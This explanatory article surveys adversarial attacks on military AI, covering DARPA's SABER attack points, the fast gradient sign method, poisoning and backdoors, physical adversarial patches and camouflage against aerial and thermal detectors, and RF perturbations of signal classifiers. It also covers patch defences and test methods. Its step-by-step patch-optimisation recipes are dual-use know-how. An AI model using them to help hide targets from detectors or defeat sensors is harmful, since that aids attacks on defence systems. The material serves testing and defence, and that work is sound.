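# Adversarial attacks on military AI, and how combined cyber and electromagnetic scenarios test defences against them

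## Where AI sits in defence systems and what counts as an attack on it

An adversarial attack on military AI is a deliberate attempt to make the AI in a military system give a wrong answer, or no useful answer, while the system depends on it. Armed forces use AI to recognise targets, steer vehicles, analyse the radio spectrum and defend computer networks. Enemies have long shot at military equipment, jammed its radios and broken into its computers, and now they can also attack the AI. Unlike older software, which follows rules written by a programmer, an AI model learns its task from examples, and its mistakes fall into patterns that an opponent can find and exploit.

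*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), written for the NATO-accredited Joint Air Power Competence Centre, lists vision software that picked out people and objects in Iraq and Syria, programs that track when US Air Force planes need maintenance, and autonomy for jets, drones, ground vehicles and ships. By 2026 AI was routinely flying mock fighter dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, has tested four uncrewed ground vehicles that detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. Alhajjar thinks it unwise to hope that attacks on such AI will be rare, because an enemy has the time and means to prepare them, and commanders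 most want to send robots into contested areas, where the enemy has most control over the surroundings.

### From sensor to action

A drone that searches for vehicles is an example of an AI-enabled system, meaning a military system with at least one critical part that depends on a working AI model. In the drone, that part is an object detector. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), which announces a programme that attacks AI-enabled systems in field exercises, uses a similar example.

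The drone's daylight camera and thermal imager produce a stream of frames. A small computer feeds each frame to the detector, which outputs boxes around the vehicles in view, each with a label and a confidence score. Other software uses the boxes to keep the camera on the truck, report its position or, on an armed drone, aim at it. This use of a trained model on new data is called inference, and the software that runs the model is the inference engine. The model is modest in size. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders to assume a graphics processor and a "small" discriminative model, which sorts its inputs into categories rather than generating content.

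The recordings also take a slower route, over a data link to the ground, where software stores them and staff select and label the useful ones. Developers train a new version of the detector on the labelled images, evaluate it, package it and add it to a library of models. An orchestrator, the program that manages deployment, then sends the new version to the drone. The drone's recordings therefore shape the detector it will carry later, and the enemy controls part of what they show.

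Eight points on this loop are open to attack, according to SABER's manager, the Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, his briefing to bidders:

1. The scene during data collection. An enemy who expects the recordings to become training data can arrange what the drone films, with decoys for instance, so that the next model learns something false.
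2. The sensors. The attacker tampers with the camera or the thermal imager, or directs energy into it.
3. The feed from the sensors to the data store. The attacker corrupts recordings on their way.
4. The database. An intruder changes stored images or their labels.
5. The model. An intruder alters its weights, the numbers that training has set.
6. The inference feed. The attacker degrades the live stream of data that reaches the detector in flight.
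7. The model's answers. By sending many inputs and noting the outputs, the attacker works out how the model behaves or recreates some of its training data.
8. The scene during the mission. The attacker shows the camera a trigger for a hidden fault planted earlier, or an adversarial patch, which is a printed pattern that misleads the detector.

Points 1 and 8 may require only access to the ground under the drone. Points 4 and 5 usually require network access. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee that studied AI testing for the US Air Force considered cyber access to the data, the model or the surrounding software the most likely danger, ahead of every risk specific to AI. Academic research has focused on other risks, and Bastian complained that most of it ignores both the full pipeline and whether anyone could physically carry out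 the attack.

### Cyber operations, jamming and spoofing

A cyber operation uses computers and networks to get into a system and read, change or block what it holds. In an operation against the drone, an attacker might steal a login to the image store, or swap the model file while the orchestrator is sending it.

Electronic warfare (EW), which current US doctrine calls electromagnetic warfare, uses electromagnetic energy to sense, deceive or disrupt. A jammer blocks a signal with interference, and a spoofer replaces it with a believable false one. In satellite navigation, a jammed receiver loses its position, while a spoofed one keeps reporting a position that is wrong. DARPA also counts emissions that degrade sensing instruments as EW, and since light is electromagnetic, a beam that dazzles a camera qualifies.

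EW also affects AI less directly. Developers are adding autonomy to drones because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Bastian sketched how an attacker could exploit this by first using EW to remove human control, then manipulating what reaches the sensors to redirect the drone. The jamming doesn't alter the model, but it leaves no one to correct the model's errors.

### Adversarial examples, poisoning and theft

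Write the detector as a function f, simplified so that it takes an image x, which to a computer is a long list of numbers, and returns one label. Suppose that f(x) = y, where y is the correct label, "truck". An adversarial example is a changed image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the list of changes, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. The limit is needed because anyone can change the answer by painting over the whole picture. Researchers measure size by the largest change to any one value, the overall magnitude of the change, or the number of values changed. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) equals a label that the attacker chose, such as "bus".

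An attacker who has the model can compute δ. In training, developers calculate how the model's error L depends on each weight and adjust the weights to reduce it. The attacker calculates how L depends on each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), does so in a single step:

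δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The method changes every input value by the same small amount, ε, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a model labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each value was changed by 0.007, the model labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The vision-software company Ultralytics quotes these figures in its glossary.

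Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small step to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a model's score is roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. With 150,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a step of 0.007, each input contributes only 0.00007 on average, but the score moves by 10.5.

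On a battlefield, an attacker can rarely edit an image's pixels. They have to alter a physical object, such as a truck, or the ground around it, and the result depends on angle, light, weather and glare. Attacks on other kinds of data face different limits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks that altered network traffic must still follow the rules of the application that receives it, so methods built for images cannot be applied to it directly.

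Evasion means changing the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. Attackers usually do this with adversarial examples. Poisoning means changing the training data or the model itself so that it learns a fault. One form of poisoning is the backdoor, a fault that has no effect until a chosen trigger appears, such as a certain marking on a vehicle's roof. A backdoor attacker must control both the training data and the input during the mission, and NIST knows of no other attack in the literature that requires both. In model theft, or extraction, the attacker recovers the model's design or builds a working copy; related attacks recover facts about the training data. Theft alone causes no wrong output, but the attacker can use a copy to practise evasion.

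### How much the attacker knows

The calculation of δ above assumed that the attacker has the model. Not every attacker does, so testers grade attackers by access level. DARPA planned experiments at four levels, which it calls white, gray, black and hidden box.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022) describes how a military enemy could gain this knowledge, either by identifying the open-source parts that developers built on or by getting into the code base and decompiling it. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its weights. A black-box attacker can feed the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside, as when troops capture a locked device with the AI aboard. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than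 1,000 queries, according to NIST. A hidden-box attacker has no access to the model and guesses from the other side's surveillance habits what AI it probably uses.

The civilian vocabulary has no fourth level. NIST uses "black box" for attackers with minimal knowledge and sometimes none, so the term leaves it unclear whether the attacker in a published result could query the target, which makes a large difference for a drone over hostile territory.

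An attacker without access to a model can still try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute model, computing adversarial examples on it, and hoping that they also fool the real one. Bastian reported a test of this on face matching, with a ResNet50 network as the deployed system and a DenseNet121 as the enemy's substitute. Attacks computed on the substitute with the fast gradient sign method substantially reduced the deployed matcher's performance over 100,000 image pairs. However, the two networks had been trained on separate portions of the same public collection of faces. An enemy guessing at a classified set of thermal images would have to train the substitute on much less similar data.

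Opinions differ on how well laboratory results carry over to military use. The National Academies committee found that attacks which need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections, though it allowed that attacks transferred from another model might get round this. RAND, the US research organisation, described white-box attacks with digital delivery as "a best-case scenario for Red", the attacking side. DARPA went further on its *SABER* programme page, writing that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. Laboratory success rates are best read as an upper limit, because they show what an attacker could do with full access to the model. Only testing can measure how far results in a field exercise would fall short of that limit.

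### Vector and effect

An attack vector is the route by which an attack reaches the AI: physical objects, radio or light emissions, software access or crafted inputs. An AI attack effect is a resulting change in the AI's output that degrades or denies the system's function. Distinguishing the two settles many arguments about what counts as an attack on AI. Bastian distinguished them in a two-by-two table, and only the top row falls within SABER's scope. The examples here are added for illustration.

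| | Cyber or EW vector | AI vector |
|---|---|---|
| **AI effect** | Cyber or EW attack on an AI-enabled system: an intruder alters the detector's weights | AI-informed attack on an AI-enabled system: a computed pattern hides a truck from the detector |
| **Cyber or EW effect** | Traditional cyber or EW attack: an intruder seizes the steering | AI-assisted cyber or EW attack: an AI agent breaks into a network |

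News coverage often concerns the bottom right cell, where AI is the attacker's tool and the victim may have no AI at all. For example, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports, citing documents, that the US military wants autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries.

DARPA counts it as an attack on AI if an intruder alters the sensor input or the model's weights to make an autonomous vehicle steer into a ditch, but not if the intruder causes the same crash by sending commands straight to the steering. Stealing the weights counts when the theft helps a later attack on the AI. The theft may be one step in an attack chain (military sources say "kill chain"), the ordered steps that an attacker must complete to produce an effect. For example, an attacker might break in, copy the weights, use them to compute an adversarial patch, and get the patch onto a truck.

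Bidders asked DARPA about borderline cases. Tampering with the software environment in which the model runs is in scope, but a cyber attack on the other side's command posts is not. One bidder asked about output that is "correct" by some objective measure but triggers a weakness in the code that receives it. DARPA accepted this so long as it has the intended operational effect. Another asked about an input that the AI handles correctly but that later causes a cyber effect, and DARPA answered that it does not care about creating cyber effects. These two cases are very similar, and a test team would have to decide between them by asking whether the AI's output caused the mission to fail or only some other program failed.

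Separating attacks specific to AI from ordinary cyberattacks helps testers, who already have established ways to examine ordinary cyber weaknesses, but an enemy has no reason to limit itself to one kind. The National Academies committee judged that even in AI-enabled systems, conventional threats such as software flaws, insiders and denial of service often outweigh the threats specific to AI.

### Developmental and operational testing

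Armed forces put a system through developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing looks for faults during design, while engineers can still fix them cheaply; the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists avoiding "costly rework" as one of its aims. Operational testing has real users operate the system in realistic conditions to judge whether it is fit for use. For cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) includes maintainers, administrators, the help desk and cyber threats in those conditions, as applicable. In such tests, a red team plays the enemy against a blue team of operators or developers, and the equipment that one attacks and the other defends is called the system under test.

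The US Department of Defense issued its rules for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in December 2024. Under these rules, testers keep a separate set of test data that has no items in common with the developers' sets and is never shared with them. The manual lists robustness against adversarial inputs as something to measure, yet it says only that testing of the model "may include" evaluation under adversarial attack, while it uses "must" for tests of the model inside the whole system. It does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

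AI security testing lagged behind the rules. In March 2025, Bastian compared the Department's six phases of cyber testing, which run from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, with their equivalents for AI security. He could identify equivalents for only three phases, of which two were concepts and the third consisted of isolated searches for vulnerabilities. Cyber testing has since advanced with a new manual on developmental testing for all the Department's systems, as Jamison reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026).

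Some attacks will get past both developmental and operational tests. The National Academies committee expects developmental tests on held-out data to catch poisoning that lowers a detector's accuracy below the required level, and operational tests to catch damage from the environment. A backdoor, however, doesn't affect accuracy until its trigger appears, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The committee advised making backdoors hard to plant and using a monitor to detect drops in the running model's performance. Testers can then simulate a backdoor and check that the monitor detects it.

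### Defences that act on their own

When a monitor raises an alarm, a person still has to decide what to do. In an autonomous defensive response, the system selects and carries out a protective action without waiting for a person. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives separate advice for systems with little or no human involvement.

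Some of these defences are software that protects networks, for instance by isolating a computer that seems to be infected. Bastian examined an earlier arrangement, in which AI ranked alerts and suggested actions to a human analyst, and found that an attacker could poison the AI by planting odd behaviour in the traffic from which it learns what is normal, so that a later intrusion does not stand out. Without an analyst to check the AI's decisions, a false alarm can cut off a healthy computer. Other defences act in the physical world, such as jammers that choose their own signals, counter-drone systems, and vehicles that switch to a backup sensor when they detect interference. Their errors can jam friendly radios or bring down a friendly aircraft.

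## Deceiving cameras and other imaging sensors

An enemy who controls the ground below a drone can attack its object detector with objects placed in the camera's view. An adversarial patch is a pattern fixed to a vehicle or laid on the ground beside it. Adversarial camouflage covers the whole vehicle with the pattern, so that part of it is visible from any side. Both are usually meant to hide a target. A decoy makes the detector report a target that isn't there, which wastes the other side's weapons or its analysts' time. Radar imaging and lidar can be deceived in similar ways, but the attacker has to shape reflected signals instead of colours.

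### Computing a pattern that works from many views

The adversarial examples described earlier change every pixel of one picture by a small amount. A patch changes a small area as much as the attacker likes, but it has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet, since the drone may come from any direction, at noon or at dusk. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern that does best on average:

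p* = arg max_p E_{x,t} [ L( f( A(x, p, t) ), y ) ].

The symbols f, x, y and L have the same meanings as before. The pattern is p, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of size or brightness. The function A pastes the transformed pattern into the picture, and E is the average over many pictures and transformations. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a rifle.

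Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied the method to cars seen from above:

1. They photographed the scene from the air, ran the detector on the pictures and kept the box it drew around each car.
2. They started with a patch of random colours and pasted it onto every car.
3. At each pasting they varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast and added noise, to imitate careless placement, an imperfect printer and changing light.
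4. They ran the detector again and noted the highest objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object at all. A detector drops boxes that score below a threshold, so a low enough score hides the car.
5. They added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
6. They calculated how the total depended on each pixel of the patch, adjusted the pixels to lower it, and repeated the process. The detector itself never changed.

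The quantity they minimised for each picture was

max(S) + a · NPS(p) + b · TV(p),

where S is the set of objectness scores, NPS is the printability penalty, TV is the smoothness penalty, and a and b set their weights. Step 6 requires white-box access, or else a substitute model and a patch that transfers.

Distance limits the detail a camera can record, however well an attack pattern is optimised. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed a two-metre roof decal for a camera that covers 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, so the decal spans only about 36 pixels. Its digital version had 256 colour cells along each side, about seven for every pixel, and the camera averages such fine detail away. Printing also dulled the colours. A chart of 216 colours was about 46% less vivid than requested after the team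 printed and scanned it.

Averaging over many views also weakens the attack. Shrestha and colleagues measured this on a segmentation model, which marks each pixel of a picture as vehicle or something else. On 24 pictures, decals computed separately for each picture, with no printing limits, made the model miss 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle and view made it miss 6.5%. With printing limits, the figures were 26.2% and 3.0%. Success with a patch computed for one picture is therefore weak evidence that a patch would work on a moving truck.

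### Camouflage, heat and disguise

A vehicle's curved surfaces make camouflage harder to optimise than a flat patch. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes the first physical adversarial camouflage for vehicles. The attacker trained a second neural network to imitate the simulator that rendered the painted vehicle and the detector, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. Newer methods use rendering software through which the attacker can calculate gradients directly. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested its patterns in a driving simulator from eight elevation angles, at every two degrees around the car.

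A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, not their colour. The power emitted per unit of area is εσT⁴, where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant and ε is the emissivity, a property of the surface between 0 and 1. An attacker can therefore change the thermal image by altering the temperature or the emissivity. At the same temperature, a surface with an emissivity of 0.3 emits less than a third as much as one with 0.95, though it also reflects more heat from its surroundings. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists attacks that use boards of small light bulbs, clothing with insulating material, boards that combine materials of different emissivity, and hot or cold blocks. *AdvDyn* (2026) reports that heat patterns outdoors blur at the edges and drift with the temperature. To counter this, it proposes a patch whose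 emissivity changes.

A disguise leaves the target visible but makes a detector label it as harmless. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have put dummies on uncrewed attack boats, which can make the boats look like crewed fishing craft and requires no knowledge of the detector. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) used digital images to test whether a pattern on the hull could also disguise a boat. The patterns hid boats from a shore camera's detector in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 configurations tested made the detector label a hostile boat as benign.

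### RAND's trial with a Jeep

RAND tested adversarial patches outdoors in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). In its scenario, a US force uses cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable enemy vehicle, which the enemy wants to keep hidden. The team left the study of decoys for later work.

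For the camera tests, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote site with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed one or more printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, processed the video. The attacker had every advantage, including full knowledge of the detectors and a patch optimised for changes in size.

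The patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors when they were pasted digitally into pictures. On the real Jeep, they worked only at low altitude. At 100 feet, they made detectors register one vehicle as two objects. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. The team took 250 kilometres as a realistic distance for an aircraft, and inferred that an enemy would then need patches at least the size of football fields and could use them only for targets that rarely move. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

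The trial covered one vehicle at one site, and the team reported the altitude at which the effect vanished instead of a physical success rate. The detectors were also poorly suited to the task, since none had a class for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep a building. The 100-foot limit applies only to that camera and those patches, because a longer lens puts more pixels on the same pattern.

Du and colleagues found effects at greater heights. They put patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. From the building, the patched cars kept between 20% and 34% of their normal objectness score. From the drone, one car kept 21%, another 51% and the third 75%. If an unpatched car scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the detector would miss the first car but still detect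 the third. Strips laid on the ground around the car beat the roof patch in digital tests but did worse in the field, where two cars kept 43% and 75% of their scores.

Woo and Lee (2026) suggest in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, while strips on the ground lose their alignment. Their digital results are new, but their table of physical results is the one Du and colleagues published in 2021, so the two papers report a single field trial.

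### Tests since 2025

Shrestha and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of the recent aerial tests. They rendered 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres, and compared each optimised decal with an ordinary design of the same size. Across four detectors, optimising the decal raised the share of vehicles missed by at most 2.6 percentage points. RetinaNet, to which the attacker had full access, missed 5.3% of vehicles with an optimised decal and 3.4% with the ordinary one. Some segmentation models did far worse, and one missed 67% to 77% of vehicles with optimised decals, against 17% with the ordinary design.

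The team then printed decals at reduced scale and photographed them on die-cast model vehicles, but none succeeded. With zero successes in n trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − α^(1/n) at confidence level 1 − α. The team put this upper bound at 13.3%, which corresponds to about 21 trials at the usual 95% level. The simulated rate was 12.1%, below that bound, so the experiment could not distinguish an attack that fails in print from one that works as predicted.

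Other physical tests produced much higher success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports rates of 66% to 73%, depending on the type of detector, for camouflage on a 1:18 model car photographed at various angles and distances. Those rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests of a cold patch against infrared pedestrian detectors. The patch uses smooth shapes, which suit thermal images better than fine texture, and the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals. However, people are easier to cover than trucks with hot engines, so the result may not carry over to vehicles.

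The highest success rate comes from the least realistic set-up. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with a 3D-printed car, 18 centimetres long, placed in front of a scene projected on a whiteboard. There were too few test images to calculate the usual accuracy score.

Scale models are valid substitutes for full-size targets in some respects. An object of length L at distance d spans fL/d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so shrinking the object and the distance by the same factor leaves its size in the image unchanged. But the air between camera and target doesn't scale in the same way, and a photograph of a model on a table shows no effects of haze, engine vibration or dust.

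### Why a per-frame result is not a mission result

Most of these figures count pictures or frames, but a system that follows a target works with tracks. A tracker links detections across frames and usually confirms a target only after several of them. Suppose it needs three detections in five frames, and let q be the chance of a detection in any one frame. If the frames are independent of one another, the chance of confirmation is

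P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

With q = 0.9, P is 99.1%. A patch that lowers q to 0.4 lowers P to 31.7%.

But at 30 frames per second, the tracker processes six such blocks every second. If detection in each frame is independent of the others, the chance that at least one block confirms the patched vehicle is 1 − 0.683⁶, or 90%, after one second and 99% after two. A patch that hides the vehicle in 60% of frames therefore delays confirmation of the enemy vehicle by about a second.

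Zhang and colleagues made a similar argument. They calculated that even a patch that works in 99% of frames lets the detector detect a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which they thought was enough for a clever algorithm to build a track. Whether it is enough depends heavily on the tracker. Under the three-in-five rule, a detection rate of 1% would confirm the vehicle about once in five hours, counting separate blocks of five frames. A tracker that joins detections several seconds apart would confirm it far more often but would also produce more false tracks.

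Both calculations assume that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as Zhang and colleagues state in a note, but real errors tend to cluster. Angle, distance and light hardly change in the thirtieth of a second between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, every frame of a pass has the same outcome, and the chance of confirmation equals the per-frame rate however long the drone watches.

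| Chance of confirming the track | q = 0.9 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five frames, independent errors | 99% | 32% |
| Five frames, identical errors | 90% | 40% |
| One second, independent errors | over 99.9% | 90% |
| One second, identical errors | 90% | 40% |

Clustering of missed frames slightly helps the defender against the patch over five frames, but it greatly helps the attacker over a second or more, because 60% of passes then end with no track. A test that records only the share of frames missed cannot distinguish these cases, so testers also need to record the length of each run of consecutive misses and the number of passes that end without a track.

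### The dispute over realism

Critics argue that much of this research assumes conditions an enemy would not have. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Gilmer and colleagues that found many of the field's threat models unrealistic or contrived. They add that an enemy cannot control the angle or zoom of the camera looking for it. Glare, weather and motion blur also degrade the adversarial pattern.

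Tests with control patches give the critics their best evidence, because anything stuck on a roof hides part of the car. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, fell from 56% to 20% when a patch of random colours covered the roof. An optimised patch lowered it to 6%. The random patch accounted for 36 of the 50 percentage points lost, and a tarpaulin might have much of the same effect. The distinction makes little difference to a commander who loses sight of a truck, but it matters to testers who must decide whether the AI has a weakness of its own.

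Other researchers reply that an attacker can include each obstacle in the optimisation. *VFACamou* (2026) takes this approach with clothing meant to hide people from drones, and reports that its printed textures still worked outdoors as pose, angle and distance changed. In digital tests, one texture's success rate ranged from about 40% to 96% across eight detectors, so an attacker still benefits greatly from knowing which detector the drone carries.

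The evidence is mixed on whether including weather effects in the optimisation makes patches more effective. Du and colleagues added simulated rain, snow and fog and got weaker patches, even when they tested them in simulated bad weather. Woo and Lee drew the same conclusion from objectness scores, but their average precision results suggest the opposite. Roof patches optimised with weather effects lowered average precision to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for patches optimised without them.

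A second sensor is a bigger obstacle for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that a printed patch would not fool imaging radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. A second sensor protects less if both are cameras, since the researchers who built the light-bulb board later extended it to attack visible and infrared detectors at the same time.

Combining sensors also introduces new failures. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had lidar, radar and a camera, but its software discarded an object's history whenever the object's label changed, which happened at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. An attacker could exploit such a design by making the label change repeatedly, without having to hide the object.

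The published results so far suggest that patches are a threat at short range, against a detector the attacker knows. There is little evidence that they can hide a moving vehicle from a distant aircraft with several sensors, though none of these studies fully tested this.

### Defences and adaptive attackers

Some defences change how the system uses its detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend processing each image at several sizes with separate models, because a patch that works at one size will probably fail at another. On a small image-classification task, they also tested keeping models in reserve in case an enemy steals the one in use. Three models that split the training data each did worse under a black-box attack than one model trained on all of it, with accuracies of 10% to 12% compared with 18%.

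Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using pictures of people. Under attack, the detectors' average precision was 31% without a defence. The best defence, NutNet, which uses a generative model to spot regions that don't resemble normal images, raised it to 77%. PAD, which cuts out suspicious regions with a large segmentation model, reached 76% but needed about 30 seconds per image. On the team's hardware, even the fastest defence took longer than the 33 milliseconds available for each frame of video at 30 frames per second.

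These scores come from tests in which the attacker ignores the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and optimises the patch against both it and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. For example, one defence smooths areas with sharp pixel changes, and the attacker beats it by also optimising the patch to be smooth. PAD held up well because its complexity makes useful gradients hard to calculate. Two others also resisted because they check for properties that make a patch effective, such as unusually strong activity inside the detector, and removing those properties makes the patch much weaker.

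Defences that did well in one test did not always do well in another. In a test using photographs of 30 printed patches at distances up to nine metres, PAD fell behind many of its rivals because it misidentified people as patches and erased them. Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog, evaded most defences, though they were also weaker attacks. Retraining three of the defences on a broader collection of patches raised average precision by 15 points. The gain on unfamiliar patches was uneven. Against one type absent from the new training data, one defence rose from 4% to 71% and another only from 18% to 22%.

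Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can succeed. The limits are strict, typically a maximum size and number of patches, and an enemy can exceed them. In a comparison using a single patch, the two certified defences reached about 69% average precision on one detector, and NutNet reached 87%. One of the certified defences requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

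Reifschneider's defence for ports compares the camera's output with data that is harder to fake, because an enemy can fool the camera. A simple version raises an alarm when radar tracks a boat that the camera does not report. This catches a hidden boat but not one disguised so that the camera reports it as a fishing vessel. The fuller version checks whether the boat moves like a fishing vessel by comparing its speed and rate of approach with those of real traffic. In simulated attacks, boats labelled recreational headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots. The check on rate of approach flagged 94% to 95% of them, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%.

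An adaptive attacker can stay below both thresholds by moving slowly, but needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles that way. An attacker who approaches at an angle and turns late can cut the warning time to about a minute. The two checks together also flagged 12.3% of innocent recreational boats.

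## Attacks through the radio spectrum, radar and navigation

An enemy can reach a drone's AI through its camera, and also by transmitting from a distance into its other inputs. The drone receives satellite navigation signals, exchanges radio messages with its operator and may carry radar or lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

People often use "jamming" for three different attacks. Jamming in the strict sense drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Both work whether or not the receiver contains AI. The third, an adversarial perturbation, is a weak emission that makes a learned model misread the original signal but leaves it readable to ordinary electronics.

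### How much power a jammer needs

Radio waves spread out as they travel, so their strength falls with the square of the distance. With nothing in the way, the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver is

J/S = (PⱼGⱼ / PₛGₛ) · (dₛ/dⱼ)².

P is the transmitted power, G is how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver, and d is the distance to the receiver. The subscript j stands for the jammer and s for the wanted signal. Suppose a jammer has the same kind of antenna as the friendly transmitter and a tenth of its power, but is a tenth as far from the receiver. The ratio is 0.1 × 10² = 10, so the jamming arrives ten times stronger than the wanted signal. Engineers write this as 10 decibels (dB), which is ten times the logarithm of the ratio. On the same scale, 20 dB means a hundred times stronger and −30 dB a thousand times weaker.

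Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the distance to the satellite, dₛ, is so large. If a satellite 20,000 kilometres away sends the equivalent of 500 watts towards the receiver, the signal from a one-watt jammer 10 kilometres away arrives (1/500) × 2,000² = 8,000 times stronger, or 39 dB. Receivers can use the satellites' known codes to recover a signal much weaker than the interference, but strong enough interference still blocks it. Hills that block the jammer's signal also help the defender, as do antennas that reject signals from the horizon.

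Radar follows a different rule because its signal has to travel to the target and back. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, while the signal from a jammer on the target travels only one way and weakens with the square. When the target halves its distance, the echo grows 16-fold and the jamming only fourfold. At some range, the echo therefore becomes strong enough for the radar to detect the target despite the jamming.

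### Misleading a signal classifier

Signal classifiers are models that sort transmissions. Some recognise a transmission's modulation, the way it encodes data, which an interception system or jammer can use to choose its targets. Others identify individual radios by small flaws in their hardware, or detect drones by their radio links. The Australian company DroneShield says its RfAI-3 engine detects even uncatalogued drone emissions (Military Embedded Systems, *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*).

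Researchers measure the strength of an attack on a classifier by the perturbation-to-signal ratio,

PSR = 10 log₁₀(Pᵥ/Pₓ),

where Pᵥ is the power of the perturbation and Pₓ that of the original signal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested a model that told ten small radios apart with 97.6% accuracy. A perturbation at −30 dB, computed separately for each transmission, cut its accuracy to 5.2%. Random noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

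An attacker cannot compute a new perturbation for a transmission that is already arriving, so the team also tried a universal perturbation, a single waveform meant to work on any transmission. They computed it on a substitute model and tested it on different radios and days. It still made the real model misidentify 81.7% of transmissions. Impersonating one chosen radio took far more power. When the perturbation was 30 dB weaker than the signal, the model attributed only 21.3% of transmissions to that radio. When it was 5 dB weaker, with almost a third of the signal's power, the share reached about 98.9%.

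In all of these tests, however, the team added the perturbation to recorded data just before the classifier read it. Over the air, the receiver gets

r(t) = hₛ s(t) + hⱼ δ(t − τ) + n(t),

where s is the signal, δ the perturbation and n the noise. The factors hₛ and hⱼ describe how the two paths through the air weaken each transmission and shift its phase, its position within the wave cycle. The delay τ is the timing error between the two. On stored data, the attacker can set hⱼ to 1 and τ to 0. In the field they know neither, and a wrong phase can turn a push across the model's decision boundary into a push away from it. Noise can also bury a perturbation that the attacker has deliberately kept weak.

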